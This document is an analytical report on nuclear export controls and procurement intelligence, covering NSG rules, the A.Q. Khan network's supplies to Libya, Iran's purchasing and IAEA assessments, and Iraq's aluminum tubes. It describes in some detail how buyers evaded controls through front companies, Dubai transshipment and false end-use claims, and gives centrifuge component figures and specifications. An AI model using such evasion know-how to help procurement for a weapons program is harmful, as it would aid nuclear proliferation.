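
No set of technical thresholds can cover every useful good. In 2004 the NSG added a catch-all control, which requires an exporter to get authorization for an unlisted item that is or may be intended for use in connection with a "nuclear explosive activity". This rule can apply to any good, including copper conductor, cement or a tube one millimeter too narrow for the list, depending on what somebody knows or suspects about the buyer.

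The main weakness of a catch-all rule is that it applies only when somebody knows or suspects that the goods are meant for a prohibited use. When the named customer is a university or a trading company in a third country, the exporter may have no reason for doubt. Universal Voltronics accepted Iraq's innocent explanation for ordering its power supplies, and a catch-all rule would probably not have changed that. The rule helps most when an intelligence service already suspects the buyer and can warn the exporter in time.

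The catch-all paragraph is also narrower than the rule for listed goods. Governments should refuse to sell goods on the dual-use list for a nuclear explosive activity or for an "unsafeguarded nuclear fuel-cycle activity", a term that includes a secret enrichment plant. The catch-all paragraph mentions only the explosive activity, which the guidelines define as work on an explosive device or its components. On a strict reading, unlisted pumps for an undeclared centrifuge plant need authorization only if someone connects the plant to a bomb. A government could reasonably argue that a secret plant has no other likely purpose, and the guidelines allow it to control more than they require. But a government that wants to approve the sale could use the strict reading.

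Members notify each other when they refuse to export listed goods, but the guidelines only encourage them to share information about refusals under the catch-all rule. When one country refuses a buyer under that rule, the next country the buyer tries may therefore not know, which is most likely to help buyers of goods below the control thresholds.

### Changing the lists

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) decides by consensus among 48 governments. Its technical experts draft entries for new technology and discuss dropping controls on goods that have become too widely available to control, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's brief *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025). A review from 2010 to 2013 produced 54 amendments, but recent changes have been much smaller. The only change in 2025, according to the NSG, was to the entry for turboexpanders, cooling machines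 used in heavy-water production. Members adjusted the entry's temperature range and added helium. In the same year, the Zangger Committee relaxed its controls on heavy water that isn't for use in a reactor.

Changes to the NSG's control lists take time to reach exporters. The NSG puts amendments on its website each year, the IAEA publishes them formally every three years, and each government chooses which of the two to act on. The European Union adopted the NSG's July 2024 text in November 2025, according to its *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). The United States took longer on some items. *Export Regulations Revised to Reflect Nuclear Group Changes*, a note from the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes one American rule that adopted changes agreed in June 2019 together with others from June 2022. As a result, the same good may need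 a license in one member country but not in another for some time after each change.

Consensus also means that any member can block an amendment, and since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 there has been reason to worry that Russia would. Russia has not stopped amendments altogether. An IAEA circular of September 2022 carried a revision that the NSG had sent in July in the name of governments including Russia, and members agreed further changes in each of the next three years. Russia and Ukraine were also both still on the Zangger Committee in March 2026. However, the NSG meets in confidence, so outsiders can't tell which proposals Russia or any other member has blocked. Members agreed only one amendment in 2025, which might mean that little needed changing or that they could agree on little.

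Suppliers outside the NSG are a more obvious gap. India, Pakistan, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are not members. A 2004 Security Council resolution requires every state to have effective export controls. Non-members can also declare that they follow the NSG's guidelines, but the group doesn't check whether they do. Membership doesn't guarantee effective controls either. China belongs to the NSG, but C4ADS found that about a third of the top suppliers to Pakistan's known procurement companies were in mainland China.

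Governments outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) complain that its members meet in private and write rules for everyone else's trade. Some suspect the purpose is to keep nuclear technology from them. The NSG denies this and points out that it publishes its decisions. Its *NSG Part 1 & 2 Control Lists Updated* (2023) includes documents explaining the reasons for that year's changes. These help exporters understand why a figure changed, but they don't give non-members a vote.

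The complaint about fairness is stronger in India's case. In 2008 the NSG allowed its members to sell listed goods to India for civil plants under IAEA safeguards, although India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept other nuclear plants outside safeguards. India's commitments in return included separating its civil and military plants and continuing its moratorium on tests. Even so, the members had made an exception to their 1992 rule for the country whose test had led them to form the group.

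## How did purchases help expose the A.Q. Khan network and Libya?

India's 1974 nuclear test also sped up Pakistan's pursuit of a bomb. The metallurgist A.Q. Khan built Pakistan's centrifuge plant largely with parts from Europe. British officials heard about one of the more revealing purchase inquiries as early as 1975 but saw little wrong with it. Khan later used a similar group of suppliers to sell centrifuges abroad, and by then Western intelligence had people inside his network. In 2003, the seizure of one cargo gave the United States and Britain evidence they could show to Libya.

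### Pakistan's inquiries in Europe

In the first half of the 1970s, Khan worked in the Netherlands for a company involved in building an enrichment plant. He obtained Dutch and German centrifuge designs and had taken them to Pakistan by 1976. By most accounts he also took a list of the project's suppliers. The list may have saved him nearly as much time as the designs, because those firms already knew how to make the parts.

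A centrifuge plant needs inverters, also called frequency changers. In 1975 Pakistan approached Emerson, an American company with a factory in Swindon, England, about buying some. Officials in Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, which were partners in enrichment, knew of the approach by that October, but none of them proposed further action. A British Foreign Office file, *Pages 185-186 from FCO 96/1077* (2023), gives three reasons: the model was unclassified, so the inquiry gave no reason to suspect a security breach in the Netherlands; inverters had many uses outside nuclear work; and Pakistan did not then count as a "sensitive" country. The first two reasons were reasonable, although Khan had in fact breached security in the Netherlands. The third is hard to defend, since India had tested a nuclear explosive the year before.

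Washington knew even less. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, has a State Department memo with a British paper on the inverters attached. The paper lists an ordnance factory in Rawalpindi as the intended user. Textile firms use such inverters to make synthetic fiber, so an ordnance factory was not an obvious customer, but an American official told the British he had "no information" of any Pakistani work on centrifuges.

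In 1978 a German company called TEAM bought inverters from Emerson for Pakistan. India's foreign minister told the Rajya Sabha (1978), the upper house of parliament, that Britain did not control such equipment at the time, so TEAM could export it freely. Frank Allaun, a Labour member of the British parliament, asked about the sale that July. In August another consignment left for Pakistan, and the government assured him that it was a common industrial power supply unrelated to the contract, according to *Page 9 from FCO 372113* (2023).

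Britain began requiring licenses for inverters of 600 to 2,000 Hz on 9 November 1978. In July 1979, Allaun complained in parliament that a third of the order had gone to Pakistan before the government stopped it (Hansard, 1979). He also said that the August consignment had turned out to be relevant to the weapons program after all. A minister in the new government replied that he could not account for a decision made under the previous one.

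By then a ban could do little. The contract in dispute was for 12 large inverters worth £1.25 million, and their specification suggested a nuclear use, according to *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023). But the buyer already had similar machines from an earlier contract and engineers trained to repair them. It also had enough information to have an ordinary electronics firm make more, according to *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023).

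Britain also asked other suppliers to take similar steps. The State Department's *UK Approach to Supplier Governments on Pakistan* (1978), a cable to American embassies, passed on the British view that Pakistan's "piecemeal" purchases were for a centrifuge plant. A month later the CIA warned that Pakistan might still obtain the main components it lacked. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, judges the British effort "too little, too late". Officials had been right that inverters have many uses, but they had ended their inquiry there when they could have asked why this buyer wanted them.

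### How the network sold centrifuges

Khan's laboratory at Kahuta produced enough highly enriched uranium for Pakistan's first nuclear tests in 1998. By then he was also selling the kinds of goods he had learned to buy. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Libya describes his network as "one-stop shopping" for a state that wanted a centrifuge program. The network offered machines, designs and introductions to suppliers.

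The most detailed public account of how the business worked is the Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004). It relies heavily on statements to investigators by B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had reason to play down his own part. Tahir's family company, SMB Group, dealt in computers. He met Khan after 1985 while selling air conditioning to Khan's laboratory, and from the mid-1990s he arranged shipments for him, including one to Iran. He described the network as a loose group of profit-seeking middlemen with no fixed hierarchy, several of whom had known Khan since the 1980s or earlier.

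Suppliers elsewhere sent parts to a trading company in Dubai, the network's hub, and Tahir or others then sent them on. A manufacturer's paperwork therefore listed a customer in Dubai, and the manufacturer might never learn the real destination.

Libya was slow to become a large customer. Khan offered centrifuge technology to a Libyan official in January 1984, but Libya declined because it lacked the people and industry to use it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008). Libya later paid for information on Khan's older machine, which the IAEA calls the L-1, and thought it got poor value. A UN embargo interrupted the deal in 1992, and much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai.

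Libya returned to the network in 1995 and in 1997 received 20 assembled L-1 centrifuges, with components for another 200. In September 2000 it received two of a more advanced model, the L-2. It then ordered 5,000 L-2s and later raised the order to 10,000, along with the piping, vacuum equipment and drive systems to run them. The IAEA's August 2004 *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* confirms, from investigations in several countries, that the network arranged the production and delivery of parts for 10,000 machines.

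Nobody in the network could make all this, so it spread the work among firms and middlemen in 13 countries. The table combines the IAEA's findings with the allegations in the police report.

| What Libya wanted | How the network supplied it |
|---|---|
| Uranium hexafluoride | About 2 tonnes of a planned 20, delivered in 2000 and 2001 |
| A workshop to make centrifuge parts in Libya | Machine tools from Spain and Italy, and courses in Spain for Libyan technicians |
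| Valves and other fittings | Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, sourced them from European companies and sent them through Dubai |
| Electrical cabinets and voltage regulators | A Turkish engineer, through Dubai |
| Stationary aluminum parts | SCOPE, a factory in Malaysia |
| L-2 rotors | None delivered |

### The factory in Malaysia

Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, was a new subsidiary of a Malaysian oil-services group. According to VOA, the American government broadcaster, the group's major shareholder was the son of Malaysia's prime minister. SCOPE's factory in Shah Alam had about 30 permanent staff, who made parts for cars and the oil and gas industry. Tahir offered SCOPE a one-off order worth about 13 million ringgit, or more than $3 million, and said the parts were for the oil and gas business in Dubai.

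Tahir also sent Friedrich Tinner's son Urs to work there as a technical consultant from April 2002. Urs Tinner installed machine tools from Britain, France and Taiwan, some of them bought through his brother Marco's Swiss company. Staff noticed that he always took back his drawings when a component was finished, and that he erased the copies on the factory's computer. He said he was protecting trade secrets, and they believed him. When he left in October 2003, he took the computer's hard disk and his own personnel file.

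SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminum from the Singapore subsidiary of a German metal company. The alloys, 6061 and 6082, are ordinary structural grades, well below the strength at which Nuclear Suppliers Group controls begin. A rotor needs stronger metal, but SCOPE was making parts that don't spin. It shipped the parts to a trading company in Dubai in four batches between December 2002 and August 2003.

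An analyst with all of SCOPE's invoices would have seen a small engineering firm buying uncontrolled metal and selling machined parts to Dubai. The secrecy about the drawings was odd, but it did not show up in trade records. Malaysia was not a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and its police concluded that SCOPE had broken no Malaysian law. They also accepted that the company's managers did not know what they were making.

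### The seizure of the BBC China

American and British agencies already knew much about the network before the ship sailed. By 2000 they had information that it was sending centrifuge technology to Libya. By March 2002 British analysts had located Khan's base in Dubai and his production in Malaysia, and had identified Tahir as one of his associates. They were also learning which banks and shipping companies the network used. The governments held off acting so the agencies could learn more about Khan's other customers, but by early 2003 Britain was worried about how fast Libya might progress.

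Tahir sent the cargo from Dubai, and the agencies traced it through several stages of its journey. British and American officials, with help from Germany and Italy, then had the German-owned *BBC China* diverted to the Italian port of Taranto on its way to Libya. The search there was aimed at this cargo, although a commentary in The Washington Times (2007) presents it as part of a general program for checking ships.

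On 4 October 2003 officials searched the ship and removed five containers bound for Libya. The containers held wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo. The Malaysian police list more than 25,000 aluminum parts of nine kinds, including 10,549 positioners, 4,525 flanges, and 2,208 each of casings, molecular pumps and crash rings.

The shipment contained exactly the same number of three different parts, which suggests they were sets for many copies of the same machine. If each centrifuge took one casing, the shipment had enough casings for a little over a fifth of Libya's order. It contained no rotors, and the police doubted that SCOPE could make any.

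Malaysia's nuclear specialists could not positively identify the parts as centrifuge components from photographs. They said similar parts could go into many industrial or household devices, and that an observer would first need to know about the network to recognize them. Malaysia had an interest in this conclusion because of the prime minister's son, and photographs are a poor substitute for the parts. Still, the specialists had a point that the parts would have meant little to someone who found them by chance. The WMD Commission calls the seized material "definitive proof" of a secret enrichment program, but by then the agencies knew the sender, the customer and the designs behind the order.

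The search missed one container of L-2 components, which reached Libya in March 2004, according to the IAEA's May 2004 report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*. Libya had renounced its program by then and reported the container. Tahir also claimed that the ship had carried aluminum castings and a dynamo from a Turkish supplier for Libya's workshop, and that officials let these through. He said he sent electrical equipment to Libya two weeks after the seizure without any trouble.

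CIA and MI6 officers took the evidence to the Malaysian police on 10 November. Malaysia arrested Tahir the following May. Dawn's *Suspect in nuclear scandal arrested* reports that the government held him as a threat to national security under a law that allowed indefinite detention without trial.

### What Libya disclosed

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would abandon its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. Inspectors arrived within weeks, and the centrifuge equipment left for the United States between January and March 2004. Libya confirmed that its nuclear program had aimed at weapons since the mid-1980s. Some outside specialists were surprised, including Jon Wolfsthal of the Carnegie Endowment, who cited the effort's duration, depth and size (Los Angeles Times, 2004).

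The inspections also showed how far Libya was from a bomb. It had produced no enriched uranium. It had begun three small groups of L-1 machines but finished none before moving the equipment in April 2002 for security reasons. Inspectors found the L-2 components still in their boxes. A uranium conversion plant that Libya bought in the 1980s had come without assembly or operating instructions, and without the equipment to make the gas that centrifuges need.

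American analysts overestimated how quickly Libya could build a nuclear weapon. They had once regarded Libya as what the WMD Commission calls "an inept bungler", but when evidence of the new orders arrived, they adopted a worst-case view. A 1999 estimate had put the earliest date for a Libyan weapon at 2015, and a 2001 estimate moved it to 2007. The new date assumed foreign help, and the CIA added a warning about technical difficulties. A 2004 estimate judged the 2007 date unrealistic and found that it had not allowed for the problems Libya faced. The commission thinks that collectors supplied so much intelligence about procurement that analysts may have given it too much weight.

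Inspectors also learned about Khan's other dealings from Libya's papers and equipment. The centrifuge drawings shared features with designs and parts that the IAEA had seen in Iran, which suggested a common source. Iranian scientists told the agency that they had seen, and received, some of the equipment from Libya's suspended order that was stored in Dubai. American analysts concluded in 2005 that Libya's uranium hexafluoride had come from North Korea, but in 2008 the IAEA still could not confirm its origin.

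Libya also handed over documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon, which it had received in late 2001 or early 2002. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn relayed an American press report that the design was originally Chinese. Libya said it had never acted on the documents. This surprised the IAEA, given how much Libya was spending on enrichment, but the agency found no sign of weapon work.

More worryingly, the IAEA learned that members of the network held weapon information themselves, much of it in electronic form. Some of it was more up to date than a related document found in Iran. Anyone with the files could copy them and send them to any number of customers, so the seizure of casings at Taranto and the arrests that followed could not establish who else had the designs.

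### Informants and purchase records

The WMD Commission reports that an operation the CIA's director described as "operational daring" revealed Khan as the source of Libya's weapon design. Further details are classified. *AQ Khan Redux*, from the Royal United Services Institute in London, refers to "moles inside the network itself". Urs Tinner, who supervised the making of the parts, claimed on Swiss television in 2009 that he had tipped off the CIA about the shipment.

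Much of what the informants reported was about purchases, so the agencies were doing procurement intelligence in the broad sense, but they seem to have learned of the orders largely from people inside the network. No official account attributes the network's discovery to an export license application, a routine customs check or a worried manufacturer. Tahir's suppliers did leave records, but these were scattered over 13 countries and full of false or incomplete descriptions.

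Procurement records helped more once investigators knew where to look. Malaysian police used delivery notes to trace SCOPE's shipments to Dubai, and found one consignment that Urs Tinner had redirected from the addressee to another company. The IAEA checked Libya's declarations against payment and shipping documents.

Libya first told the IAEA that its dealings with the A.Q. Khan network began in 1995. Members of the network contradicted this, and Libya revised its history in 2007 and 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*. Shipping documents and manufacturers' letters then supported the revised account of a 1991 deal.

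According to RUSI, the seized cargo also let the United States and Britain show Libya what they knew without exposing some of their sources. A government can deny an anonymous allegation much more easily than it can explain away crates of centrifuge parts addressed to it.

### Why Libya gave up

The simplest explanation is that Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, was frightened. According to the commentary in The Washington Times, he "immediately capitulated" after the seizure, when the United States had just overthrown Saddam Hussein.

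The order of events doesn't fit that version. When President Bush announced Libya's decision, he said Libyan envoys had first made contact about nine months earlier, around the time of the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. That was more than six months before officials boarded the *BBC China*. To attract foreign investment, Gaddafi had been trying to improve relations with the West since the late 1990s, partly by settling the dispute over the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing. American political analysts had already suggested that giving up his weapons would be a natural next step. His nuclear program was also going badly, and the WMD Commission thinks this may have been one of his reasons for the decision.

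But the secret talks don't fully explain Gaddafi's behavior either, because Libya kept buying while they went on. SCOPE sent its last batch to Dubai in August 2003, and the containers seized in October were bound for Libya, which had supposedly been discussing disarmament since the spring. Gaddafi may have hoped to repair relations and keep the centrifuges, or he may have left the orders running until he was sure of a deal.

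The commission calls the seizure "a critical factor" in Libya's decision to open its programs to inspection. Its source is an interview with CIA officials, who had an obvious interest in making their own operation look important. But the claim is plausible if limited to the last stage of that decision, because Libya was still considering whether to make a full admission when the two governments confronted its officials with the cargo.

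The Iraq war's influence is harder to judge. If the envoys made the first approach before the invasion, the fall of Saddam can't have prompted it, but the threat of war could have. That threat probably hastened a change Gaddafi was already making for economic reasons. The seizure better explains why Libya admitted so much, and why in December. Once the Americans and British had the casings, Gaddafi could no longer negotiate over his weapons programs while denying that he was trying to enrich uranium.

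## What have purchases shown about Iran's program?

Iran says that Khan's network approached it in 1993 to offer centrifuge parts. The IAEA concluded in 2007 that Libya had ordered most of the equipment the network delivered to Iran between 1994 and 1996. Western intelligence agencies were reading some Iranian orders in those years, and newspapers were already writing about a secret centrifuge program. But the public did not learn where Iran meant to put its centrifuges until 2002.

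### What Iran bought

In the 1970s Iran signed contracts worth around $10 billion with Western suppliers for nuclear power and fuel services. The suppliers did not fulfill them after the 1979 revolution. Iranian officials told the IAEA that Iran then tried and failed to get reactors from several other countries, and decided in the mid-1980s to buy enrichment technology on the black market. In February 1987 the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, which runs the civil program, wrote to the prime minister that the work "should be treated fully confidentially".

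That year the network offered Iran a disassembled centrifuge, drawings for a plant and materials for 2,000 machines, according to the IAEA papers attached to *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 2006). Iran says it accepted only drawings and some components of two machines. These were P-1s, a design Libya also bought. Iran says only three researchers worked on the design until 1993.

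Iran received components for 500 more centrifuges and a duplicate set of drawings in deliveries from 1994 to 1996, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004). The parts were of poor quality, and in 1996 the network compensated Iran with drawings of the more advanced P-2 centrifuge.

Once Iran got the P-1 working in the late 1990s, it needed materials more than parts. It bought maraging steel, high-strength aluminum and vacuum equipment abroad, and made the components in workshops that mostly belonged to its military industries. In 2001 it began building two enrichment plants at Natanz, in central Iran. The pilot plant was to hold about 1,000 centrifuges and the main one more than 50,000.

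Iran gave the P-2 centrifuge design to a private company in 2002. The owner said he could get nearly everything in Iran except bearings, oils and magnets. He bought 150 magnets and tried to buy tens of thousands more, but the suppliers cancelled the orders. A laboratory might want 150 such magnets, but it is hard to see why anyone would want tens of thousands except to equip an enrichment plant.

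The IAEA also followed at least one false lead. It had an indication that Iran had acquired P-2 centrifuges or components in the 1990s, but later could not substantiate it.

### What outsiders knew before August 2002

In 1993, press reports claimed that Sharif University of Technology in Tehran was buying goods for a secret centrifuge program. Israel Defense's *Unmasking Iran's "Research Institute"* credits a 1997 article in the Nonproliferation Review with first exposing the Physics Research Center, a body with military ties that was behind much of the buying. Iran Watch's *Physics Research Center (PHRC)* reports that the British government identified the center as a buyer for nuclear weapons work in February 1998.

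In July 2000 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a plant at Esfahan to make uranium hexafluoride gas, and said that the gas would be enriched abroad. Anyone who had also read the press reports had good reason to ask whether Iran planned to enrich it at home.

None of this evidence pointed to a location. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, publicly named Natanz and a heavy-water site at Arak. The exiles may not have discovered Natanz. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control analyst, has argued that American intelligence was already watching the site. If so, the public record does not settle whether the agencies found it through purchases, satellite images or informants. The exiles described Natanz only as a fuel plant. That December, analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), the Washington group that David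 Albright heads, concluded from commercial satellite images that it was probably for centrifuges.

Satellite images could not show whether Iran had already enriched uranium somewhere else. According to the IAEA (2003), inspectors raised open-source reports in February 2003 about the workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran. Iran admitted making centrifuge parts there but denied using nuclear material. In March it refused to let inspectors take samples, and it renovated part of the workshop to hide what had happened.

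The Los Angeles Times' *Gaps Seen in Iran's Nuclear Disclosure* reports that tests still found traces of highly enriched uranium despite the renovation, after which Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye. Iran said the traces had come in on parts bought abroad. Diplomats told the newspaper that inspectors were confident the parts had come from Pakistan through Khan's network. The sampling therefore exposed a lie about nuclear material and gave evidence of where Iran had bought parts.

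Purchase records were most useful afterward, for checking Iran's account. The IAEA compared that account with supplier interviews and its own procurement inquiries, and found that the dates and quantities Iran gave for its steel and aluminum matched. This was a weaker check on whether Iran had declared everything than on the accuracy of what it had declared.

### The Physics Research Center's telexes

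The best public sample of Iran's purchasing is a set of about 1,600 telexes, which are typed messages sent between numbered machines. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) published its studies of them in 2012. The telexes date from the late 1980s and early 1990s and concern orders by the Physics Research Center, which Iran set up in 1989 at Lavisan-Shian, a military site in north Tehran.

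Albright and Brannan say in *The Physics Research Center Telexes* that the center sought goods for centrifuges, uranium conversion and heavy-water production. It also asked for technical information and for computer codes that could help a weapons program. Western governments had seen the telexes long before the public did. Global Issues' *Misread Telexes Led Analysts to See Iran Nuclear Arms Programme* (2014) reports that American, British, German and Israeli intelligence agencies shared them.

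The center often bought in other organizations' names. Orders went out from Sharif University, but the center and its head, Abbas Shahmoradi, appeared as the party responsible for payment. The center also used Amir Kabir University, probably as a front, to order an American minicomputer, and it used the name of Kala Naft, a purchasing company for the oil and gas industry. After the 1993 press reports about Sharif, the center used that university's name less.

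One episode shows how the cover worked. In 1991 the head of Sharif, Ali Akbar Salehi, signed a guarantee to a European supplier that its goods would be used for teaching, demonstrations or student research and not for military purposes. Shahmoradi handled the order. When the supplier couldn't get its money from an Iranian bank's branch in Frankfurt, the branch sent its questions to the research center's telex number. Salehi later became foreign minister, and in 2015 he signed the agreement under which the IAEA was to settle its remaining questions about Iran's past work.

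Iran said the center's purpose was to prepare for nuclear attacks and accidents, treat casualties and advise the defense ministry. It told the IAEA that Shahmoradi had helped the university buy equipment for teaching and research. Global Issues similarly argues that analysts misread the telexes. It says all the goods had other uses and that analysts became suspicious because the requests carried the center's telex number.

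Several of the messages fit both accounts. The university wrote that Shahmoradi had "full authority" over purchases, including opening letters of credit. It could have written this as a front, or because it had asked a well-connected colleague to buy things for it. The bank's questions would have gone to his office in either case.

Two other finds are harder to explain away. In one exchange, Sharif stated or implied that it wanted "components for nuclear research and uranium enrichment", and the supplier refused to quote because it feared breaking export laws. That request doesn't fit well with student experiments. However, ISIS withheld the message's file number to protect the company, so outsiders can't easily check the wording. Related orders carried a number that Albright and Brannan tie to the center's centrifuge department.

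The other find is a whole body counter, a machine that measures the radioactivity in a person. Albright and Brannan (2012), in *The Telexes*, trace an order for these machines. The supplier understood that they were for Sharif University, but one turned up in a trailer at Lavisan-Shian, so the university story was false for that order. This order is the best proof of deception about the buyer, but it also best fits Iran's account of what the buyer did, because a center that studied how to treat victims of nuclear accidents would want a whole body counter.

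The telexes are strong evidence that a military-linked body was secretly exploring how to make nuclear material. Albright and Brannan go further and infer that it ran a parallel program meant to lay the basis for nuclear weapons. The codes somewhat support that inference. The centrifuge and conversion goods don't, because a secret program to make reactor fuel would have needed them too.

### How the IAEA weighed the evidence

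In 2006 the IAEA found particles of enriched uranium on some of the center's equipment. In February 2008 it judged that Iran's explanations of the university purchases were not inconsistent with what it knew, but it kept asking about purchases by military-related institutes.

A much more alarming IAEA assessment (2011) reported information from member states that the center had managed an undeclared nuclear program, and that its work had passed to a project called the AMAD Plan by the early 2000s. People in that project had tried to buy high-speed cameras, fast electronic switches and neutron sources, all of which have civil uses but would also help in developing a nuclear explosive. Private companies allegedly provided cover for the purchases.

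The IAEA called its information "overall, credible". It relied mainly on more than a thousand pages of documents from one member state, which Iran called forged, and treated procurement data from over ten states as corroboration. This is a sensible way to use purchases, because an order for a camera is stronger evidence when a document describes an experiment that needs one. The claim that the sources were independent is weaker, because several governments had been sharing the same intercepts. Their agreement may have been weaker evidence than agreement among that many independent sources. The IAEA also had its own evidence, including interviews with people who had taken part.

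The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) added almost nothing on purchases. Iran admitted asking about a high-speed camera but said that it was for conventional work and that it never bought one. Iran again denied that a named company had tried to get the switches. The agency had received no new information about purchases since 2011 and knew of no weapon-relevant buying attempts after 2007. It thought Iran had disguised its purchases mainly to keep its fuel program supplied despite sanctions.

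The IAEA's 2015 report concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organization suited to coordinating work on a nuclear explosive. EA WorldView quotes the report as saying that the work did not go beyond "feasibility and scientific studies" and the acquisition of some relevant skills. The IAEA also found no sign of a fuel program beyond what Iran had belatedly declared. The telexes suggest that the Physics Research Center wanted its own enrichment plant, but inspectors found no evidence that it built one.

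### The UN panel and the purchasing channel

The Security Council banned sales of sensitive nuclear goods to Iran in 2006, and in 2010 it created a panel of experts to report on violations. According to the UN Panel of Experts on Iran's *Final Report* (2011), the panel consulted governments, inspected incidents they reported and reviewed their accounts of how they carried out the sanctions. The panel therefore had little access to information that governments chose not to share.

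The UN Panel of Experts' *Final Report of the Panel of Experts on Iran* (2015) came out in June 2015, during the last months of negotiations on a nuclear deal. The panel had confirmed no new case of illicit buying in the past year. According to the Wisconsin Project's *U.N. Panel Reports “Drastic” Reduction in Reporting on Illicit Iranian Procurement*, the panel suggested that Iran might be buying less, or that governments might be keeping quiet to avoid upsetting the talks. Germany's domestic intelligence service later reported that Iranian attempts to buy sensitive goods there had stayed frequent in 2015, which favors the second explanation.

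In the older cases the report described, buyers still used front companies and third countries. They also gave false end uses and removed Iranian ports from shipping papers. That December, the chairman of the sanctions committee told the Security Council that the panel had found that an attempt to buy bars of Grade 5 titanium alloy broke the rules, according to the United Nations' *7583rd Security Council Meeting*. Aircraft makers and many other firms use that alloy, but the panel did not need to know what the bars were for to find a violation.

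The 2015 deal, which limited Iran's enrichment in return for sanctions relief, replaced the ban with a purchasing channel. If a company wanted to sell Iran goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists, its government had to send a proposal to the Security Council. A working group of the deal's members reviewed the proposal, and the council approved or refused it. The exporting government was also supposed to be able to check how Iran used dual-use goods.

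This gave procurement analysts a legal route to compare secret purchases against, which they rarely have. If Iran could buy a controlled valve openly for a declared plant, a secret order for the same valve became much more suspicious. But the channel was a useful signal only if companies used it, and governments submitted just a few dozen proposals in its first few years. Many banks and exporters avoided Iran altogether, and the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, so the small number is weak evidence of how much Iran needed or what it bought elsewhere.

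### After the strikes of 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June, attacking Natanz, Esfahan and Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. UN sanctions returned in late September after Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal that Russia and China couldn't veto, though both rejected the move as invalid. Their objection matters for procurement intelligence because a UN sanctions panel depends on Security Council members to appoint it and give it information, and China has been an important source of Iran's imports.

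In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that American forces had boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean the month before and seized cargo going from China to Iran. An official told the newspaper that the goods had both civil and military uses and could help make conventional weapons. A country recovering from a war orders strong metals, electronics and machine tools for many reasons, so such purchases may be for missiles or factories rather than centrifuges.

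Rebuilding a large enrichment plant would still leave signs, because Iran would probably need carbon fiber or special steel, vacuum equipment and frequency changers in amounts that are hard to hide completely. A small plant might not, because Iran might be able to build it from parts it already had. Iran stopped letting the IAEA monitor its centrifuge manufacturing in 2021, so nobody outside the country knew how many finished parts it had in storage when the bombing began. If Iran ordered little, that could mean it was rebuilding slowly or using those stored parts.

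Satellite images showed Iran digging at a mountain near Natanz after the strikes. Such images can't show what will go into a tunnel, but equipment orders might narrow that down if someone could link them to the site.

### The decision to build a weapon

In 2007 the IAEA reviewed two decades of Iranian purchases and declined to say what the program had originally been for, citing "the dual nature of enrichment technology". The same centrifuges can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, depending on how the operators connect them and how long they run them. Even a complete list of what Iran had ordered for Natanz would not have shown whether its leaders wanted fuel or a bomb.

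Purchases could also mislead about the direction of Iran's program. Information from member states indicated that senior officials ordered work on the AMAD Plan to stop in late 2003. Meanwhile, the enrichment program grew, and by November 2007 Iran had installed 18 groups of 164 centrifuges at Natanz. To someone counting centrifuge parts, Iran would have appeared to be moving steadily toward a bomb in the years after it had stopped its organized work on one. Analysts needed documents and human sources to learn of the halt, and the IAEA had less information about what happened afterward.

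Iran's leaders may also have wanted the ability to build a weapon without having decided to build one. They would then have placed nearly all the same orders as under a firm plan, except for a few items for the weapon itself. Those items are small, mostly have other uses, and might have been in the country for twenty years.

By June 2025 Iran needed to buy even less. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, most of the way to weapons grade, and inspectors lost track of the material after the bombing. If Iran could still reach it, a modest number of centrifuges could enrich it the rest of the way. Like Iraq's crash program of 1990, this would require no orders from foreign suppliers. Intelligence agencies would be more likely to detect it by intercepting a conversation or seeing someone move the containers.

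## Did Iraq's aluminum tubes fit centrifuges or rockets?

Analysts disagreed about whether the aluminum tubes that Iraq tried to buy from late 2000 had anything to do with uranium enrichment. This was a more basic dispute than the one over Iran, which by 2003 admitted that it was building centrifuges, so the argument was over what it wanted the enriched uranium for.

According to a book passage quoted by National Review, all the American agencies agreed that the tubes could be modified to make centrifuge rotors. They disagreed about what Iraq intended to do with the tubes. How well such rotors would work still mattered to that dispute, because a government that wants a bomb has little reason to choose tubes that would make very poor rotors.

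### The order

In 2000 Iraq's Military Industrialization Commission, which ran the country's arms production, set out to buy 60,000 tubes. Albright (2003), in *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes*, reconstructed the deal partly from interviews with the middlemen. A Baghdad trader named Ahmed al-Barak took the contract at about $15 a tube, or $900,000 in all, and passed it to a trading company in Jordan. That company found an Australian dealer, Garry Cordukes, whose firm had ties to a Chinese aluminum mill near Hong Kong.

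Iraq wanted 7075-T6 aluminum tubes with an outside diameter of 81 mm, a length of 900 mm and walls 3.3 mm thick, anodized to give them a hard oxide layer that resists corrosion. The mill did not make tube of that diameter. Cordukes sent samples 70 mm wide, but the buyers insisted on 81 mm.

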